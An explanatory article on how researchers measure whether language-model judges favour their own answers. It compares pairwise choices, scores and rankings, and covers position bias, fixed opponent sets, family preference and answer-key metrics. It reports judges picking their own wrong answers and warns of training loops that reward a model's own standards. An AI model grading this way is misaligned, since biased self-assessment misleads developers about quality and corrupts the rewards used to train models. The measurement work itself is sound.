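# Measuring whether AI judges favour their own answers: fixed opponents, pairwise choices, scores and rankings

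## What is evaluator favouritism, and in what formats do models judge answers?

Evaluator favouritism is a language model's tendency to favour its own answers when it grades written answers. It matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading of other language models. A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes good summaries or gives sound medical advice usually has no answer key. People can rate the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so the developer asks another model which answer is better. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

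*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for using models as judges. On open-ended questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people's verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Model judges have since become routine in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the leaderboards built on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook for one such leaderboard, uses model judges both to compare answers head-to-head and to check answers against fixed criteria.

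Judges also help to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those with the highest rewards. When no program can check an answer, a judge's grade can serve as the reward. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the model being trained judges its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify, and the training improves both its grading and its answers.

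If a judge favours its own answers, the leaderboard is wrong and training may reward the wrong things. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that the bias moved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical chat, by up to 10 points, which could easily reorder the top models. They also warn of a loop in training, in which a model keeps improving by its own standards without getting better at the task. Artificial Analysis tries to limit the bias by drawing the judge for many comparisons from a panel of three models, each from a different developer. This reduces the favouritism but doesn't remove it, since a model on the panel still judges roughly a third of its own matches.

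### Preference and bias

The *evaluator*, or judge, is the model that assesses answers, and an *evaluatee* is a model whose answers it assesses. One model can be both, which puts its neutrality in doubt. In what follows, "self" refers only to where a text came from and doesn't imply that the model has a notion of itself. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

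*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, whether or not their quality justifies it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, count it as self-preference when a judge compares its own answer with another model's and picks its own. They mention a broader usage that also covers favouring answers that merely resemble the judge's own, but keep to the narrow one. *Self-preference bias* is the part of self-preference that the quality of the answers does not justify.

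Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 80 times. Its self-preference is 80%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the judge is biased or just writes better answers, and it also depends on how strong the other model is. If an answer key also ranks the judge's answer higher on those same 80 questions, there is no bias. If the key ranks the judge's answer higher on only 50, at least 30 of the verdicts were undeserved. To measure bias, researchers therefore need a *reference label*, a verdict they treat as correct, which may come from a test, an answer key, people or other models.

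Real judges show the same ambiguity. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then judge all eight answers to each. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but outside judges also rated Opus the best of the eight, so its win rate alone doesn't show favouritism. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. Win rate alone would miss that favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that handle images as well as text, both object to win rates because they don't separate favouritism from answer quality.

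*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) describes a case in which two models, acting as judges, each preferred their own answer, but only one preference counted as bias. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then listed some. The human rater preferred the answer without the explanation, so GPT-4's choice counted as bias and GPT-3.5-Turbo's as good judgment. Another rater might have preferred GPT-4's answer, which would have reversed the labels.

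Judges can also be biased against their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues found that three older open models undervalued theirs relative to human verdicts. A judge may also overrate its own answers simply because it overrates everyone's, which is called *leniency*. Pombal and colleagues account for this by checking whether a judge overrates itself more than it overrates unrelated models.

*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from related models, meaning those from the same developer or series, as when Google's Gemma 3 27B favours answers from Gemma 3 12B. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its smaller relative with how often other judges pick it. The Gemma judge picked its relative 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, while the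 Qwen judge picked its relative 2.8 points less often. These effects are small and come from one task. Ansari and colleagues report a family preference about as large as the self-preference, but their family average includes the judge's own answers, so it cannot separate the two. Pombal and colleagues exclude the judge's own answers from the family figure.

### Early history, 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues gave the effect its first common name, "self-enhancement bias", a term they borrowed from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so the team declined to say whether the bias existed.

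A year later, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles, and showed self-preference without using human ratings. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 0.7 preference over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 0.6 preference over GPT-4's, the two numbers add up to more than 1, so the judges cannot both be right. All their pairs of models came out above 1. They also trained models to recognise their own writing and found that self-preference rose in step with recognition, which they took as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes self-preference. All of these models are long obsolete, and mostly the vocabulary and methods from this period are still in use.

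### What the judge sees and what it returns

Studies of favouritism disagree partly because they give the judge different tasks. The usual names for these tasks conflate what the judge is given, which may be one answer, two, or a longer list, with what it returns. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) separates the two, so the tasks can be arranged in a grid.

| The judge sees | Returns a choice | Returns numbers | Returns criterion verdicts | Returns an order |
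|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | — | Pointwise scoring | Rubric scoring | — |
| Two answers | Pairwise comparison | Scoring two answers together | A choice on each criterion | Same as a choice |
| A list | Picking the best | Scoring the whole list together | Rubric scoring, answer by answer | Ranking |

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *pointwise scoring*, it reads a single answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. One of the prompts in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) combines these formats by showing the judge two answers at once and asking for a rating from 1 to 9 for each. These scores are not pointwise because the judge sees both answers. Both this format and pointwise scoring are kinds of *scalar scoring*, the general term for any judgment given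 as a number.

*Rubric scoring* breaks the judgment into small yes-or-no questions about whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of criteria met. In one test that Pombal and colleagues use, a criterion might be that the answer contains no commas. Ansari and colleagues use the word "rubric" more loosely. Their rubric scores are ratings from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, so they belong under scoring on the grid.

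Judging eight models in pairs takes 28 comparisons per question, while scoring them separately takes eight scores, and the gap widens as more models are added. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that scores may miss slight differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge changes. Wataoka and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because their measure of bias relies on human verdicts, which are more consistent when people see two texts side by side. Rubrics require neither an opponent nor a numerical scale.

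Researchers can obtain a *ranking* in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing. They can ask the judge to order the whole list, sort the answers by score, or fit a rating to pairwise choices, as Artificial Analysis does with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. If a judge gives two answers 4.4 each, sorting by score leaves them tied. Asking for a ranking without ties forces the judge to separate them, and a slight bias toward its own style may then decide the order. Pairwise choices can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no single ranking can express all three results.

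Ansari and colleagues deliberately separated scores from rankings. Their judges scored all eight answers, then ranked them by overall clinical judgment, and were explicitly allowed to depart from the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outside judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so looking at its scores alone would be misleading.

The same caution applies to choices that researchers calculate from scores. If a judge gives its own answer a 4 and the rival a 3, Panickssery and colleagues divide 4 by 7 and record a preference of 0.57. Pombal and colleagues look only at which score is higher, so they would record a win. Either result may not match what the judge would choose if it saw both answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls one such mismatch the "pairwise–pointwise gap", in which a judge's choice looks decisive although its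 separate scores for the two answers barely differ.

### Position bias and judging in both orders

When a judge sees more than one answer, their order can affect its verdict, which is called *position bias*. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by showing each judge pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5, then showing the same pairs in reverse order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, mostly because Claude-v1 chose the first answer both times.

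Newer judges often show less position bias, though by no means all of them do, and the favoured position varies. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far one position's share of wins is from one half. Across 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, a split of about 69 to 31 between the two positions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and favoured the second position only slightly.

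A judge can favour neither position overall and still be unstable, if swapping the order of the answers reverses its verdicts equally often in both directions. So it is worth counting every verdict that changes after a swap, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) does with answers that contain advertising. Its eight judges changed their verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent one did so 24.4% of the time.

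For a study of favouritism this is a serious nuisance. Imagine a judge with no opinion about two answers that picks the first one 70% of the time. If the researchers always put the judge's own answer first, they will record a self-preference of 70%, and if they always put it second, 30%. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Chen and colleagues, and Pombal and colleagues after them, use this rule:

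| Verdict in one order | Verdict in the other order | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | Own answer | Own answer |
| Own answer | Tie | Own answer |
| Own answer | Other answer | Tie |
| Other answer | Tie | Other answer |
| Other answer | Other answer | Other answer |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |

When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, one way to combine its two verdicts is to let a decisive verdict override a tie and to count two contradictory verdicts as a tie. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 both writes the answers and judges them, still uses the stricter rule. The choice of rule affects the result. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 100 pairs. It picks its own answer twice in 40 pairs, picks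 its own once and declares a tie once in 20, contradicts itself in 20, and picks the rival's twice in 20. Its own answers win 60% of the pairs under the first rule and 40% under the stricter one.

There are other ways to correct for the order of the answers. Panickssery and colleagues, like Wataoka and colleagues, average the probability that the judge assigns to each option over the two orders. If the judge gives its own answer 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the result is 0.65, whereas the verdict rule would give a tie. Artificial Analysis assigns positions at random, which requires fewer judgments. The effect of position then evens out over many comparisons, but it can still change any single verdict. A list of eight answers has too many possible orders to try them all, so Ansari and colleagues shuffled the list for each judgment, estimated how much each position shifted a rank,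 and subtracted that estimate. Pointwise scoring needs no correction for order because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

Swapping also turns verdicts into ties when a judge's choices depend heavily on position, and a tie does not count as a win for the judge's own answer. A low rate of self-preference from a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore mean only that the effect of position hid any preference it had.

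## Why should every judge face the same opponents?

How often a judge picks its own answers depends on whose answers it compares them with. If one judge faces strong models and another faces weak ones, the second will pick its own answers more often even if neither is biased. The difference between their rates would then reflect the opponents as much as the judges.

Chen and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work. Some studies, including one by Zheng and colleagues, covered only a few pairs of models. Others used a *closed pool*, in which the same models serve as judges and as opponents. Each judge in a closed pool faces every model except itself, so no two judges face the same set. In the pool that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 faced two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while Llama 2 faced two stronger ones. The only opponent all three judges shared was the human who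 wrote the original summaries.

Chen and colleagues also object to the set-up used by Wataoka and colleagues, whose eight judges assessed existing pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Each judge's opponents were the models that the site had paired it with. GPT-4's opponents were mostly weak, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. If GPT-4 had agreed with people every time, it would have picked its own answers 88% of the time, which would look like extreme favouritism.

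### The fixed opponent set

The remedy is a *fixed opponent set*, in which every judge compares its own answers with those of the same models on the same questions. Chen and colleagues chose 11 judges: five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, four Llama 3 models from Meta and two Gemma 2 models from Google. They chose seven opponents of widely varying ability: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The questions came from three tests, covering mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Because the answers could be checked, the team could later identify *harmful* self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

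Each judge compares its own answers with those of the same opponents. Because the judge has to choose between two answers, being generous to both gives its own answer no advantage.

The team summarises the verdicts in a *self-preference ratio* (SPR), the share of all comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer:

$$\mathrm{SPR}_J = \frac{1}{|G| \times |D|} \sum_{g \in G} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[V_J(x, g) = \text{own}\right]$$

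Here *J* is the judge, *G* the set of opponents and *D* the set of questions. *V* is the judge's verdict on question *x* against opponent *g*, combined from both orders. The bracket is 1 if that verdict favours the judge's own answer and 0 if it favours the opponent's or is a tie. On the 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 1,931 of 3,500 comparisons, a ratio of 55.2%.

That average covers very different results against different opponents. These are the percentages for four of the judges on the mathematics problems:

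| Opponent | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.4 | 68.4 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.2 | 56.4 | 38.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.6 | 59.0 | 45.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.4 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 50.6 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.2 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Average (SPR) | 55.2 | 40.6 | 26.5 | 1.7 |

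A good reason to give every judge the same opponents is that different opponents can reverse which judge appears to prefer itself more. If Qwen2.5-72B had faced only GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had faced only Mistral-7B, the Llama judge would seem to prefer itself four times as often as the Qwen judge. Against the same opponents, the Qwen judge prefers itself more often in all seven cases.

The last column shows that Qwen2.5-3B almost never prefers its own answer, and that its rate is the same against tiny Llama-3.2-1B as against GPT-4o. If its verdicts depended on the quality of the answers, the rate should vary with the opponent. More likely, this judge either declares ties or gives contradictory verdicts when the order of the answers changes, both of which lower its rate.

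### A common yardstick that still includes quality

A small example shows what results the two designs give for unbiased judges. Suppose judges A, B and C write answers of strength 4, 2 and 1, and the chance that an answer wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which many leaderboards use to turn pairwise results into ratings. A's answer beats B's with probability 4/6 and C's with probability 4/5, so in a closed pool A picks its own answer 73% of the time on average. The fixed opponent is a fourth model of strength 1.

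| Judge | Strength | Own-win rate in the closed pool | Own-win rate against the fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.66 |

In the closed pool, A appears to favour its own answers far more than C does, partly because A faces the weaker C while C faces the stronger A. When both face the fixed opponent, the gap shrinks from 0.47 to 0.30, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in the quality of their answers.

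The mismatch in opponents matters less as the pool grows, because any two judges in a closed pool share every opponent except each other. They share one of their two opponents in a pool of three, and six of seven in a pool of eight, like the one in Ansari and colleagues' medical study. The objection is therefore strongest against small pools such as the one Panickssery and colleagues used.

A fixed opponent set makes the rates comparable, but they still depend on the quality of each judge's answers. A's rate of 0.80 is due entirely to that quality. Chen and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio rises with a judge's accuracy on the task, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. Unbiased judges such as A, B and C produce the same pattern, so the correlation alone isn't evidence of bias. The team likewise concludes that strong models prefer their own answers mostly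 because those answers are better.

### The closed pool has a known zero point

An advantage of the closed pool over the fixed set is that judges who choose only by quality, and agree about it, pick their own answers exactly 50% of the time on average, however good or bad the models are. Any two models in the pool, A and B, both judge the same two sets of answers, A's and B's. If they agree, B picks A's answer whenever A does, so their rates of picking their own answers add up to 1, as 0.67 and 0.33 do in the example. The same is true of every other pair, so the average over the whole pool is 50%. This result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

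An average above 50% therefore points to self-preference that shared standards of quality can't explain. Panickssery and colleagues applied the same rule to each pair of judges separately.

A fixed set of opponents has no such zero point. The unbiased judges in the example average 0.66, which someone expecting 0.50 would mistake for bias. A fixed set can also hide bias. Suppose all three judges treat their own answers as twice as strong as they really are. In the closed pool, their average rises from 0.50 to 0.64, which reveals the bias. Against a fixed opponent of strength 4, the same judges average exactly 0.50 and look unbiased.

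The 11 judges that Chen and colleagues tested average about 29% on the mathematics problems. That could mean the opponents were strong, there were many ties, or some judges undervalued their own answers. The average fits all three explanations, so the team needed the answer key to tell them apart.

The 50% rule has conditions of its own:

- **There are no ties, or each tie counts as half a win.** If 20% of comparisons end in ties and a tie counts as a loss, unbiased judges average 40%. Contradictory verdicts can have the same effect. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, and a rule that turns reversals into ties would have left it with hardly any wins. Their averaged probabilities avoid the problem because they always add up to 1.
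- **The judges agree about quality.** Suppose one judge writes short answers and likes short answers, while another writes long answers and likes those. Each will pick its own, and the average will exceed 50%. That is certainly self-preference, but whether it is bias depends on which length actually suits the reader.
- **The average describes only the group.** One judge that picks itself 30 points too often, alongside two fair ones, produces the same average as three judges that each do so 10 points too often. A judge that undervalues its own answers can also cancel out one that overvalues them.

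A closed pool can show that a group of judges favours itself, but a fixed set of opponents is better for comparing one judge's rate with another's. A study could use both, but it would need more comparisons.

### Which opponents should the set contain?

Results from a fixed set of opponents still depend on which opponents are in it. On the factual questions that Chen and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B has a higher ratio than Qwen2.5-72B, 57.5% compared with 52.5%. But the Qwen judge has the higher rate against Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, the two opponents that both judges beat most often. If the set contained only those two, Qwen would have the higher ratio, about 86% compared with 78% for Llama.

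Leaderboard researchers have run into the same difficulty. Many leaderboards save money by comparing every model with a single fixed opponent, called a baseline or anchor. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. One reason is that a judge's preferences don't always fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's overall, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude's 68% of the time, but they did so 72% of the time.

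Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other, instead of with a single baseline, and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings. After adjusting for answer length, they found that this raised the correlation with people's rankings on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is modest, so using a single baseline does less harm than the shifting ranks suggest.

The strength of the opponent matters too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 anchors (fixed opponents) on 750 questions, using about 866,000 comparisons by five judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the questions, so the results on those questions could not show which of the other models was better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, only 45% of the results against o3 helped to separate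 two models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, a mid-ranking model. The choice of anchor affected the final ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied rankings of models, not self-preference, but the same problem appears in the self-preference ratios. On the mathematics problems, the 11 judges' ratios range from 1.2% to 15.8% against GPT-4o and from 1.6% to 86.4% against Mistral-7B. When the opponent is very strong, the ratios are so close together that it is hard to see how the judges differ.

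It can also make the same bias look larger in one judge than in another. In the example with A, B and C, a judge that treats its own answers as twice as strong as they are gains most when the contest is close. Even against the same fixed opponent of strength 1, this bias raises A's rate by 9 points, from 0.80 to 0.89, and C's by 17 points, from 0.50 to 0.67.

Using several opponents at different levels, as Chen and colleagues did, is a sensible compromise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding anchors made rankings more accurate and less variable, though a poor first anchor could harm the rankings more than extra anchors improved them. Reporting the rate against each opponent, as Chen and colleagues do in their appendix, also lets readers check whether one or two opponents are responsible for a result.

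### Relatives among the opponents

The seven opponents include a small Llama and a small Gemma, so the Llama and Gemma judges each face an opponent from their own family, while the five Qwen judges do not. If a Llama judge favours Llama-3.2-1B's answers, it will pick its own answer less often against that opponent, and its ratio will be too low. Chen and colleagues left family preference to future work.

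In a rough check using their published figures, removing the two small relatives lowers Qwen2.5-72B's ratio on the mathematics problems from 55.2% to 48.1% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 40.6% to 33.8%. The gap between them narrows only from 14.6 to 14.3 points. Gemma-2-27B drops to 20.4% and stays well below both. The relatives don't seem to distort this comparison much, although there could still be a weak family preference.

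Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, describe a stricter separation of roles in which no judge assesses its own answers, so any favouritism they find is family preference. One judge from each of four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compares answers from all four families, two at a time and in both orders. With 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two orders and four judges, that makes 9,312 judgments.

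Each comparison is worth one point, which goes to the answer the judge prefers in both orders. If the judge's choice changes with the order, each answer gets half a point. Since every judge assesses every pair, the points it gives to the four families always average 0.5. This average follows from the scoring, so it holds even for biased judges, whereas the 50% in a closed pool holds only for unbiased ones.

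To look for family preference, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge, asking whether Qwen's answers get more points from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. They did this because comparing the points the Qwen judge gives Qwen with those it gives the other families doesn't separate preference from quality. Qwen's answers were the best of the four, so a fair judge would also give them more points. The researchers found that this comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

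| Family | Points from its own judge | Average points from the other judges | Family preference | Own judge's points for this family minus its points for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

The Yi judge favours its own family as much as the Qwen judge does. The obvious measure, in the last column, shows a strong bias for Qwen and none for Yi, because Yi's weaker answers offset its judge's preference. Across the four families, the preference averages 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

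The direction of the effect looks solid. It was positive in all 72 versions of Awuni and colleagues' analysis, which varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Its size is less certain. Estimates ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across those versions, and leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main estimate to 3.7. To check whether better answers explained the effect, the team asked people to compare 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Accounting for their judgements did not weaken the effect. However, the two people whose labels the team kept agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

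Awuni and colleagues do not specify which size of model wrote the answers. The larger model in each family judged them for the main results, and the smaller models judged the same answers in a second run. If one of these two sizes wrote them, the judges in one of the runs did assess their own work. The runs gave almost the same result, 6.7 and 6.6 points, so this probably makes little difference to the average.

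Familiarity may explain part of the preference. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, assigning each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a text both easier to predict and more likely to be chosen.

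The judges also changed their choice after a swap in the order of the answers in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. A judge that ignored order and picked a given answer with probability *p* each time would contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge's choices must therefore have depended on position, and its frequent half points probably hid some family preference. The average preference was 21.1 points among pairs judged consistently, but those pairs may be unusual, so the figure isn't a corrected estimate.

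If family preference is about 7 points, a single relative among seven opponents would change a judge's self-preference ratio by roughly one point. That agrees with the small effect of removing relatives from Chen and colleagues' comparison. Family preference matters more when the choice of judges decides close contests. A panel with one judge related to one of the two competitors reached a different result from a panel of one judge from each family in 18.5% of comparisons.

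The method could also measure self-preference if other judges compared each judge's answers with those of the same opponents. In Chen and colleagues' design, only the judge itself makes those comparisons.

### What the comparisons cost

Pairwise comparison is the most expensive way to use a fixed opponent set. With 500 prompts, 11 judges and seven opponents, the number of calls to the judges would be:

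| Format | Calculation | Calls | Answers that the judges read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison in both orders | 500 × 11 × 7 × 2 | 77,000 | 154,000 |
| Scoring one answer at a time | 500 × 11 × 8 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Ranking all eight answers | 500 × 11 | 5,500 | 44,000 |

Scoring and ranking involve eight answers because the judge also assesses its own. Ranking takes by far the fewest calls, but each call contains all eight answers, so the judges read as much as they do when scoring. The ranking total also counts only one order per list. Showing every list in two orders would take 11,000 calls, still a seventh of the pairwise total.

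A closed pool of the same 11 judges would need 110,000 pairwise calls, because each judge would have ten opponents instead of seven. If every judge compared every pair of the 11 models' answers, as Awuni and colleagues did with four families, the experiment would require 605,000 calls.

A fixed set of opponents also makes it easier to add judges. Adding a twelfth takes 7,000 more calls and doesn't change the existing results. In a closed pool, it takes 22,000 more because each existing judge must also be tested against the new one, which changes all their rates.

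## How can deserved preference be told from bias in a pairwise comparison?

Giving every judge the same opponents doesn't show whether a judge's votes for itself are deserved. To find out, some researchers check the votes against a reference label from an answer key, human votes or other models' verdicts. Others choose pairs in which neither answer is better.

### Questions with an answer key

Chen and colleagues used three tests whose answers a program could mark: MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming). To separate deserved votes from undeserved ones, they kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. If both are correct, the judge can choose only on style, and if both are wrong, there is no right verdict.

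From these pairs they calculate two ratios. The *legitimate self-preference ratio* (LSPR) is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were deserved:

$$\mathrm{LSPR} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own correct answer}}{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own answer}}$$

The *harmful self-preference propensity* (HSPP) shows how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is correct:

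$$\mathrm{HSPP} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

The team calculates each ratio separately for the seven opponents and then averages the results.

| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between task accuracy and self-preference | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
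| Qwen2.5-72B: deserved votes for itself (LSPR) | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B: picks its own wrong answer (HSPP) | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B: deserved votes for itself (LSPR) | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B: picks its own wrong answer (HSPP) | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |

Models that solve more problems prefer their own answers more often as a result, and they are also better at identifying the correct answer. On MATH500, when the largest models chose their own answers, about 95 to 97% of those choices were deserved (the figures in the paper's text are slightly lower than those in its tables). But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

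Both percentages can be true of the same judge because they have different denominators. These invented counts reproduce them:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer or declares a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 1,390 | 60 | 1,450 |
| Opponent's answer correct | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Total | 1,433 | 67 | 1,500 |

The judge picks its own answer 1,433 times, and 97% of those picks are deserved. Its own answer is wrong in only 50 pairs, but it picks that answer in 43 of them (86%).

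The 97% is weak evidence that the judge is fair. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right in 1,450 of these 1,500 pairs, which gives an LSPR of 96.7%. The ratio depends mostly on how often the judge's answers are better, so it drops against strong opponents. On MMLU, 92.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were deserved against the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but 45% were deserved against GPT-4o.

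The HSPP is more informative about bias, but for strong models it is based on very few cases. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the experiment with only 20 examples of wrong answers by Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. Their figure was 54%, compared with Chen and colleagues' 86%. One reason for the gap may be that they averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. Another is that Chen and colleagues weight all seven opponents equally, however few cases each one supplies. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against the two strongest, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Equal weighting would have raised Roytburg and colleagues' figure to 65%.

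Two of the published results also conflict. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's LSPR and HSPP are both 100%. But if all its votes for itself were deserved, it can't have picked any of its own wrong answers. The two ratios must come from different sets of verdicts, perhaps because the judge could declare a tie in one and not in the other. The 86% is therefore best taken as a sign that this judge often picks its own mistakes, not as a precise rate.

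Even a precise measure of how often a judge picks its own answers would not show why it picks them. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues also show judges the failed answers of other models.

Chen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, because even a persuasive essay contains checkable facts. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also drop pairs in which both answers are correct, where a judge's liking for its own style would be easiest to see.

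### Human votes

For open-ended questions, the obvious substitute for an answer key is a person's verdict. Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena and asked whether a judge agrees with people equally often when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

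The idea comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. Under a criterion called *equal opportunity*, a hiring program should accept the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's, and "qualified" means people preferred the answer. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the judge undervalues its own work.

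GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges. Its verdicts were:

| | GPT-4 picks its own answer | GPT-4 picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People prefer the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where they didn't. The difference gives a bias of 0.52.

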